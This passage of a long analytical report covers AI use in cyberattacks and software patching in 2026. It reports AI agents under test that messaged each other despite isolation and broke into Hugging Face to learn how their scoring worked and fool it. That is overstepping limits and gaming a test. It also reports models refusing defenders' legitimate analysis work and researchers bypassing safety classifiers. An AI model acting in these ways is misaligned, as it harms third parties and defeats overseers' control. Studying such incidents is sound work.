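Anthropic runs Claude and could watch the group use it, so AI almost certainly did much of the work. The 80–90% figure is the model's share of that work, not the labour it saved. Suppose such a campaign takes 1,000 hours of work and the model does 850, leaving 150 for people. If ordinary automated tools could have done 700 of the 1,000 hours, people without AI would have needed to do 300. AI would then have cut human labour by half, not by 85%.

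The campaign is evidence about carrying out attacks, not about discovering new flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Many of these attackers needed no software vulnerability. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters mostly got in with stolen passwords and access keys, so faster patching would do little to stop such thefts. In one case they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

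### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had managed to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were given could not be exploited. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

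One agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. Hundreds of others began working on it, and by the afternoon one of them was running code on the company's servers. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

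There is much more evidence of what the AI did in this case than in the others. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the extent of the security damage.

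OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model was an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release. Few attackers could have run hundreds of copies of such a model in July. The break-in therefore shows how fast a large group of strong agents can find and exploit a weakness, but not what criminals were doing at the time.

AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring raised the first alarm, and its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. According to Fortune (2026), they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual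 days. The company's business depends on open models, but the refusals did delay its work during an emergency.

### Zero-days in the autumn reports

Amazon reported in November that a China-linked attacker's AI agents had found and used a zero-day on their own. Amazon's investigators came across a server the attacker had left open to the public (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). The server held the usage history of Cairn, an open-source tool that coordinates AI agents, including the attacker's instructions. The attacker supplied targets and a goal, and the agents chose the steps.

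Most of the recorded attempts failed. One took 148 actions over 16 hours and achieved nothing, and another spent more than six hours guessing passwords. The agents succeeded when they found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images, and used it to take full control of a university's server. The attacker then used the same flaw against a second university. Greig reports that the maintainers fixed the flaw after Amazon told them about it, but The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) says no patched release existed. Both could be right if the fix was in the code but not yet in a release.

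This case is better evidence that AI can discover flaws than Google's May case, because the tool's history recorded what the agents did. Amazon calls the flaw a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, report or database entry. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, says the agents discovered and exploited it in minutes, but how long a skilled person would have needed is unknown. The flaw may have been easy to find, since specialised medical software may have had far less scrutiny than a browser.

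Anthropic's September report describes a larger effort to find flaws, in which a Chinese-speaking group had Claude search security and network products around the clock. One line of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several new flaws in one security product on its own test machines. It also tried to break into government organisations that used some of the products it was studying, but Anthropic does not link any successful break-in to the new flaws. In a separate case, a lone political activist used Claude to build an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, and it worked on at least four websites.

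In November 2026, Google reported on an AI system designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Google also says that an AI system autonomously turned flaws into exploits in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). These reports support the suspicion that AI is behind some of the rise in n-day attacks, but investigators would need to know how often attackers use such systems, and how often the exploits work, to estimate how many attacks AI accounts for.

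Use of these tools seems to be spreading. Greig reports that attackers used another open-source tool, Artex, against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and that the FBI issued a warning about it. Moses writes that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy machines captured records of criminal campaigns run with Artex.

### When a hint is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that within about ten minutes after he publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in a web library, his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He had thought it reasonable to discuss a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two.

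He also found that an attacker might not have needed to see the fix. His own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*), so he could have used it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, wrote the exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

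This is a problem for private disclosure, which relies on outsiders not knowing where to look. If one of the image library's maintainers had mentioned trouble with "colour lists" in a public chat on the day they confirmed the flaw, an attacker with a capable agent might have had an exploit that day, even if the maintainers had kept the details secret. Nobody could install a fix until 41 days later.

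Some maintainers had already lost faith in embargoes, agreements to keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready. In a discussion published by Openwall (2026), one participant argued for refusing embargoes on flaws found with AI because independent groups were reporting the same flaws. Linux kernel developers had also noticed these duplicate reports. A maintainer on the oss-sec mailing list wrote that he now releases each fix at once and leaves unnecessary details out of its description.

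Madhavapeddy's experience supports that approach more than it supports publishing every report immediately. If a hint is enough for some attackers, a full description will be enough for many more. He wants faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), but maintainers may not have the time. Willison quotes the maintainer of rclone, a tool for copying files, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer. About three quarters of the recent ones contained something that needed attention.

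One case can't show how often a hint is enough. Madhavapeddy knew that the flaw existed and could recognise a correct answer, while an attacker following a rumour might waste hours on false leads. His agents might also have found the flaw with no hint at all. To measure what hints add, researchers would have to set agents to find many flaws, some with hints and some without. The timing of the probes is suggestive but could be a coincidence, because websites constantly receive automated probes for common kinds of flaw. Even if someone was watching the project's code, the probes don't show that this person used AI.

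### Which attacks come to light

Investigators mostly see attackers who use a monitored service or make mistakes. Amazon learned of the attack on the universities because the attacker left a server open. Anthropic can monitor people who use Claude, but not someone who runs an open-weight model at home. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, after automatic checks or its own investigators flagged them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make attack tools such as malware. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and careful attackers may use AI differently.

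Victims often can't supply the missing details. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it could tell from the pattern of activity that AI agents were responsible, but it did not know which model they used. The public learned the rest because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which, unlike a criminal group, had kept records and let outsiders read them.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found, so they are poor evidence of what an average attacker does with AI. Like most of the firms that count exploited flaws, the companies also have products to sell, but Anthropic's reports show its own product helping criminals, which is unlikely to attract customers.

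Traces of AI in an exploit are a poor measure of how much AI added to the attacker's abilities. Many programmers now let a model write code that they could write themselves, and criminals may do the same. An attacker can also delete comments that suggest a model wrote the code, so code without them may still be AI-generated.

The background of the person using AI can help show how much the AI contributed. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on in six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the add-on. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, but AI clearly let him do something he could not have done alone.

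The evidence from real attackers is less clear. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the Chinese-speaking group with the dozen possible zero-days as two undergraduates. According to Anthropic's own report, one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. AI may have multiplied the output of people who already had some skill, rather than turning beginners into attackers.

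### Known attacks, done faster

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that AI had so far mainly sped up or scaled up known kinds of attack. The same is true of most later cases. The thefts by ShinyHunters' associates and the exploits built from patches are familiar attacks that now take less time or fewer people.

The main change since then is in how attackers find vulnerabilities. Attackers have long used zero-days, but finding one usually took a specialist, whose time would have been expensive to spend on a university's image-labelling server. In Amazon's case, agents found a zero-day during an attack without anyone telling them where to look. If that becomes cheap, attackers can use zero-days against organisations that weren't worth the cost before.

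So far there are only a few such cases. Of the attacks described here, only those on the universities and the WordPress sites involved an outside attacker using AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) against real victims. By comparison, Google counts about 11 zero-days a month that attackers exploit. Attackers may have used AI to exploit some of the others without anyone noticing.

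## Surveys and case records of patch installation

Attackers who build exploits from patches need machines that still lack those patches, and there are many. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on their machines that were on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. AI has since helped vendors release far more patches for owners to install.

### Why installation takes weeks

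Suppose a hospital has several systems that use the fictional image library, and its technicians first have to find them. The library may be inside a dozen products whose names don't mention it, and some of those products may run on machines that nobody has listed. The technicians usually can't replace the library in an X-ray viewer themselves, because the viewer's maker has to test and approve the new version. Once it is approved, they try the update on a spare machine, then wait to install it until an evening when doctors can manage without the viewer. Some devices never get an update, because the maker has closed or the hardware is too old for the new version.

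The durations in this example are invented, and each step starts when the one before it ends.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the affected machines | 10 days | 1 day |
| Waiting for the maker's approval | 30 days | 30 days |
| Testing the update | 5 days | 2 days |
| Waiting for a quiet evening | 14 days | 14 days |
| Installing and checking | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 60 days | 48 days |

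AI should be good at comparing software lists with security notices and at checking test results. The example therefore assumes large time savings on those two steps, but the whole job gets only 20% shorter. Even if they took no time, 45 days would remain. The viewer's maker could use AI in its own testing, which might save more time than anything the hospital does, but the hospital can't make it do so.

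Actual savings from AI are hard to establish because the main surveys of patching don't separate organisations that use AI for this work from those that don't. Kholoosi and colleagues found unclear responsibilities and poor coordination, which suggests a limit to the savings, because a model can do little about either. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, said that detection had become dramatically better without "a correction system that's equally sped up", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

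### What Verizon and Qualys measured

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Attackers got in through a vulnerability in 31% of them, making vulnerabilities the most common way in for the first time. Faster patching would not have prevented the other 69%, which began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords.

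CyberScoop reports that Verizon's patching figures come from a separate sample of more than 13,000 organisations. The figures cover flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, which are the flaws system owners have most reason to fix.

| Verizon's measure | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

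The two rows probably describe different groups of flaws. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, the median time to fix all of them can't be 43 days, because more than half were still open. The 43-day median must exclude most of the unfixed flaws, or measure something other than whole flaws. If it covers only the fixed flaws, organisations fully fixed about half of the 26%, or 13% of all their KEV flaws, within 43 days.

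"Fully fixed" is also a strict standard, because an organisation that has patched 495 of its 500 affected machines does not meet it. The last five could be switched-off laptops, which are harmless for now, or servers that staff are afraid to restart.

Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, reports that Verizon counted 527 million flaw instances, up 78% from 296 million a year earlier. An instance is normally one flaw on one machine, so a single flaw can produce thousands. The number of instances that organisations fixed proactively rose by only about 30%, to 63.7 million. In the queueing models, the backlog grows when there is a gap like this between arrivals and capacity.

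However, the number of different flaws was small. The median organisation had 11 KEV flaws to patch in the previous year. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that this number rose by nearly 50%, which would make about 16. A team can easily read 16 notices a year, but patching every affected machine is much harder. Tenable, a security company that contributed data to the study, found that more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched in nearly all types of product. Programming tools had the highest share of unpatched machines, followed by the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine.

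Qualys, another security company, reaches a similar conclusion from more than a billion patching records, which cover four years of KEV flaws at 10,000 organisations. But its findings don't independently confirm Verizon's, because Qualys supplied Verizon with an analysis of the same records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

The share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure rose from 56% to 63% while the volume of flaws grew to 6.5 times its 2022 level, according to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*. If both figures refer to the same flaws, then for every 100 flaws in 2022, owners closed 44 within a week and left 56 open. They now close about 240, more than five times as many, and leave about 410 open to attackers, about seven times as many.

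Qualys also compared the speed of patching and exploitation for 52 flaws that attackers had used, and found patching slower in 88% of cases, or about 46. In about half of the 52, attackers had an exploit before a patch existed, so owners could not have patched first. If all those cases are among the 46, patching was also slower for about 20 of the other 26 flaws, and faster installation could have changed the result for those 20.

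Averages hide the machines that stay unpatched longest, so Qualys proposes measuring exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each is exposed. If a company patches 1,000 laptops in three days and 20 old servers in 200 days, the laptops account for 3,000 machine-days and the servers for 4,000. The median machine is patched in three days, but the servers, about 2% of the machines, account for more than half of the exposure.

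Qualys sells software for automating this work, and argues from these figures that people patching by hand have reached their limit. Both samples probably also make ordinary organisations look better at patching than they are, because a firm that never scans its machines doesn't produce patching records.

Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic gave its first partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, so flaws found by AI can explain little of the decline from 38% to 26%. Owners were already falling behind on patching when the number of new patches began to rise sharply.

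### Old flaws that attackers still use

A third of the flaws added to CISA's KEV list this year date from 2025 or earlier. Rosendahl takes this as a sign of "patch debt", old patches that owners have never installed. But some of those flaws may date from the last weeks of 2025, and these were hardly old when CISA listed them. The flaws over two years old on VulnCheck's list are clearer evidence of patch debt.

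Old, unpatched flaws make AI more useful to attackers. When exploits were expensive to build, a criminal had little reason to write one for a four-year-old flaw in an obscure product that only a few hundred firms still ran. If a model can write the exploit for a few hundred dollars, a few victims may be enough to justify the cost. Faster discovery doesn't help defenders here, because the flaw is already known and a patch has been available for years.

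By Rosendahl's count, network equipment accounts for 27% of the entries, slightly more than before. This equipment is awkward to patch because restarting an office's only router or firewall disconnects everyone.

### The PHP and Java emergencies

In October 2026, website owners had to patch a large part of the web at short notice after researchers found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many web servers use to produce pages. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) recommended critical patches, and the foundation behind PHP told users to update or take their sites offline, according to KIRO 7's *NSA warns bugs in coding language expose government websites to potential attacks* (2026). US government websites were among those at risk.

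Taking a site offline removes the danger immediately and requires no testing. A museum can do this for a weekend with little disruption, but a hospital whose patients book appointments through its website would lose the service it wanted to protect.

Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that a serious flaw in Java followed in November. Citing The New York Times, they write that government agencies and about 90% of the 500 largest US companies use this programming language. Java is hard to track down because many programs come with their own copy of it. A technician who updates the main copy on a server may leave three others untouched, and the suppliers of those programs may each release their update on a different day.

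Large companies can hire people to deal with the extra work, but a regional hospital with four technicians can't. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found. That figure doesn't measure how long each repair took, but it shows that a bank with access to one of the best models still needed many people after the bugs were found.

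### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures hit widely used US services. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the monitoring site Downdetector received 6.4 million outage reports from US users in a week. Many people blamed hurried security patches. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reviews each failure and finds explicit reporting of vulnerability patching in only one case, at the NSA.

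| Service | Stated cause | Link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's classified network | Patches for the PHP flaws | Confirmed by officials |
| Microsoft 365 | Defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | An update, but not known to be a security patch |
| US air traffic network | Flood of data, possibly from a new router | None known |
| Workday (payroll software) | Backup site wrote to live databases | None known |
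| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Suspected |
| Apple | Internal update | Suspected |
| United Airlines, Marriott | No detailed explanation | Unknown |

Some NSA systems did not come back up after technicians patched them, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption, though sources said that intelligence work on the Middle East at the agency's Georgia site did not suffer. Less than a month earlier, the agency had publicly urged everyone to install PHP patches. It is still unclear whether AI played any part in the failure, because nobody has established whether a person or a model found the flaw in question (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

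Microsoft's failure began with a change to the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed its load tests, which mostly used weaker machines than the ones that later failed, and ran normally for more than three months. Then extra traffic arrived from the chat service Teams while some servers were out of use, which Microsoft (2026) later attributed to planned maintenance. Each server that stopped responding passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. A careful owner who waits two weeks before installing an update would not have caught a defect like this one.

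In the most damaging failure, more than 12,000 flights were cancelled on 13 November after data flooded the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that investigators were looking at a newly installed router in Arkansas. The failure had no known connection to vulnerabilities.

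The evidence for blaming patches more widely comes mainly from private conversations. Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems, according to three people who spoke to The Washington Sun (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later publicly gave the same explanation for recent banking problems (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Executives know their systems better than outsiders do, but it is also more comfortable for them to attribute problems to urgent security work than to an ordinary mistake.

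Clayton told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, a category far broader than security patches. Downdetector's head of research saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. Vasant Dhar, another professor at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had given a full explanation.

Installing more patches should cause more failures even if each patch is as reliable as before. If one installation in 1,000 breaks something important, a company that makes 100 installations a month has such a failure about every ten months. At 1,000 a month, it has one about every month. However, the number of installations doesn't rise as fast as the number of flaws fixed. Microsoft's October release fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, but Microsoft combines the fixes for each version of Windows into one update, so owners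 don't have eight times as many updates to install. Combining them also means that an owner who has trouble with one fix can't simply leave it out.

### Three-day deadlines

Officials had expected a surge of patches well before the autumn. In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", Hendrix and Faler report. In June, CISA issued BOD 26-04, the directive with the three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, partly because AI was finding a growing number of flaws, according to Inside Privacy. CISA encouraged other organisations to adopt similar rules.

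The directive's four factors produce a table of 16 risk levels, according to Tenable. An internet-facing server with a flaw that attackers already exploit automatically to take full control belongs at the top. The same flaw on an isolated machine is less urgent. The directive tightens some deadlines, but CISA lets agencies defer work on lower-risk flaws. The rules also affect some private companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, made matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

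Past performance suggests that many organisations would miss a three-day deadline. In Qualys's data, 63% of critical flaws were still open after seven days, and in Verizon's, the median time to a full fix was 14 times the new limit. These figures include flaws and machines that would get more time under the directive, and they come mostly from organisations that had no legal deadline, so they can't be used to predict how many federal agencies will comply. But agencies can't meet the deadline by working faster if a supplier takes 30 days to approve an update.

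Hugging Face estimated after its break-in that AI had saved time in the search for signs of intrusion, a task the directive requires. This is one company's estimate, and the search is a different task from installing the patch, but the same few people often do both.

Whether an owner should test a patch before installing it depends on how quickly attackers act. Suppose an outage would cost a firm £100,000 and a break-in £2 million, and that five days of testing would reduce the chance of the patch causing an outage from 5% to 1%.

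| Chance of a break-in per day of delay | Expected cost of installing at once | Expected cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | £5,000 | £3,000 |
| 0.1% | £5,000 | £11,000 |

If attackers are slow, testing the patch first costs the firm less. If AI makes a break-in five times as likely on each day of delay, the firm should install the patch at once and accept more outages. Patching quickly causes some failures, so the NSA's three days of disruption don't necessarily show carelessness. A hospital, where an outage can endanger patients, could reasonably test first in both cases.

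### Alternatives to patching everything by hand

Automatic updates remove most of the delay for phones, browsers and ordinary office computers, because the owner no longer has to find the machines or arrange a time. Their main risk is that a faulty update can break every machine at once. Vendors can limit the damage by sending each update to a small group first. If a bad update goes to 1% of 10,000 machines and the vendor stops the release when those machines fail, 100 machines break instead of 10,000. The other 9,900 get the patch a day or so later. Releasing updates in stages works well for faults that appear immediately, but it would not have caught the defect in Microsoft's July update.

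Isolating a system, for example by taking it off the internet, can protect it before a patch exists, and is often the only option for a machine that will never get one. The hospital could let its old X-ray viewer communicate only with the scanner and one server, so that an outsider can't send it a malformed image directly. But isolation is rarely complete. An attacker who takes over the server can reach the viewer again. Faghani's simulation also supports using isolation alongside faster patching, not instead of it.

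An owner can also concentrate on the flaws that attackers are likely to use. Qualys found that 357 of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, or 0.7%, were both remotely exploitable and actively used by attackers. An owner who knew in advance which flaws these were could safely leave almost all the others for the next routine update.

Nobody has such a list on the day a patch appears. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 patches a year, attackers will eventually use ten of the flaws, and a good ranking puts eight of those ten among the 100 most urgent. The technicians then have 90% fewer patches to install urgently, but two dangerous flaws wait for routine maintenance. AI may also make old rankings less reliable, because they are based on which flaws attackers have chosen to exploit, and attackers can exploit many more if each attempt takes less work.

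Prioritising flaws does not help patch the machines that are hardest to reach. The organisations in Verizon's data had only about 16 KEV flaws each, and still did not fully patch most of them. A company with such machines benefits less from picking the right 16 flaws than from having a supplier that releases updates quickly and a spare server that can take over while the first one restarts.

### Central services, hospitals, factories and small firms

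A company that runs a service centrally can protect all its customers by installing a patch once. An email provider's engineers know which servers they have, need no outside approval and can update a few machines at a time while the others carry the traffic. If AI helps them write and test a patch in a day, millions of people may be protected the next day without doing anything. Central control also means that one mistake can harm many customers at once, as happened to Microsoft's customers in 74 countries in November.

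Hospitals and factories get much less from the same AI tools. A factory may run day and night, with one planned shutdown a year, and the computer that controls its machinery may need software from a supplier that tests each new version for months. A patch that arrives three weeks sooner does not help if the shutdown is still in August, and it can lengthen the exposure window, as it did for the office server. Such owners may get more for their money from a second control computer or a well-isolated network than from a faster scanner.

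Patching at small firms varies more than their size suggests. An accountant who uses web-based email, a phone and a laptop that updates itself may get most patches sooner than a large hospital does. The same accountant may also have a ten-year-old router and a website built by a relative, with an add-on that nobody has updated since. Nobody at the firm reads CISA's list, and no survey based on scanning records will count the router. The router and website will probably remain unpatched unless the router's maker or the website's hosting company installs the patches.

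## Who can use the strongest models

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their best models for security work. Everyone else got weaker models or strong ones with filters. An accountant with a ten-year-old router will never search its code for flaws, but the router's maker could if an AI company let it use a strong enough model.

### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change in access |
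|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 Glasswing partners get Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Its verified-user programme expands to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Glasswing opens to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic | The public gets Claude Fable 5, which passes security requests to a weaker model |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic | Fable 5 is unavailable after a US government order |
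| 10 August | OpenAI | Verified users can apply for GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Verified security professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1 |
| 4 November | Moonshot | Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 5 November | OpenAI | Verified users can apply for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because it was so good at building exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more from such models in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, but thought attackers could gain first if AI companies released them carelessly.

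The organisations invited in June were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in most cases a major attack on a partner's code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

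In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. One week later it accepted less precise safeguards and released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and any that looks like security work goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's attack tasks, although nobody tried to get round the safeguards in that test. In a separate programme, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

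Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model, even if they worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several flaws and write a demonstration of one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, though Glasswing's foreign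 partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

### What verified users get and give up

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. It began verifying security workers' identities in February and relaxed its filters for those it approved, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). But in April it still gave its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to a limited number of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI forbids even trusted users to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

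Since August the programme, now called Daybreak, has had two levels. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, and it offers general models for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, which approved users can use to test exploits. The newest of these models, announced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. This is useful because the testers with AI in Yu and colleagues' trial often went out of bounds. Individuals, companies and governments can apply, and OpenAI may ask about their security skills and the work they plan to do.

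Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations until October, when it merged Glasswing with its verification programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), adds that higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as investigating break-ins, but only organisations can apply for the tier that covers penetration testing.

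All members must let Anthropic retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Monitoring helps Anthropic catch a criminal who has passed the identity check. However, a firm investigating a break-in may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send a client's code and stolen passwords to an outside service that stores them.

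Both companies have also begun to give people a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but cannot ask it to write an exploit. OpenAI launched a partner programme in June that lets security vendors build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Customers get the findings while the vendor keeps control of the model. Sharing only the results is safer than giving direct access, but the AI company still has to make sure that customers own the code they submit, since a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits.

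### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing was meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. That head start would end most clearly with the open-weight release of such a model, because no company could withdraw the model or see what people did with it.

Forecasts of that date varied. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper written soon after Glasswing began, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and concluded that adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind on its tests, which would suggest a date between August and November 2026.

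Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the strongest candidate so far for an open-weight model that builds exploits as well as Mythos Preview. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that a month later the model led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. One test score doesn't establish that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so other people may be able to restore some of the hacking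 ability that Moonshot removed.

If the two models are comparable, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about seven months. Others had much less.

| Group | Earliest access to a Mythos model | Days until 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 211 |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 155 |
| Business customers, for scans of their own code | 21 August | 75 |
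| Verified security professionals | 6 October | 29 |

The last three figures are upper limits, because the new partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, the business customers had to set up a scan, and the professionals had to apply.

Finding a flaw takes only part of this time. Suppose a software maker needs 90 days to release a patch and a typical customer needs another 43 to install it, which was the median time to a full fix in Verizon's data. The two steps take 133 days, so the maker had to find the flaw by 24 June to protect that customer by 4 November. The first partners had 11 weeks to search before 24 June and the June group had three. The customers and professionals who gained access later did so after that date. A company that only needs to fix its own servers and can do so in two weeks could have found the flaw as late as 21 October.

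Even these calculations are too favourable to owners, since organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in Verizon's sample. On 2 November, two days before K3.1 Pro's release, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported. Seven months was long enough for companies that run their own services centrally to patch them, but too short for much open-source software and for equipment whose owners must wait months for a maintenance shutdown.

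### What each group can do with access

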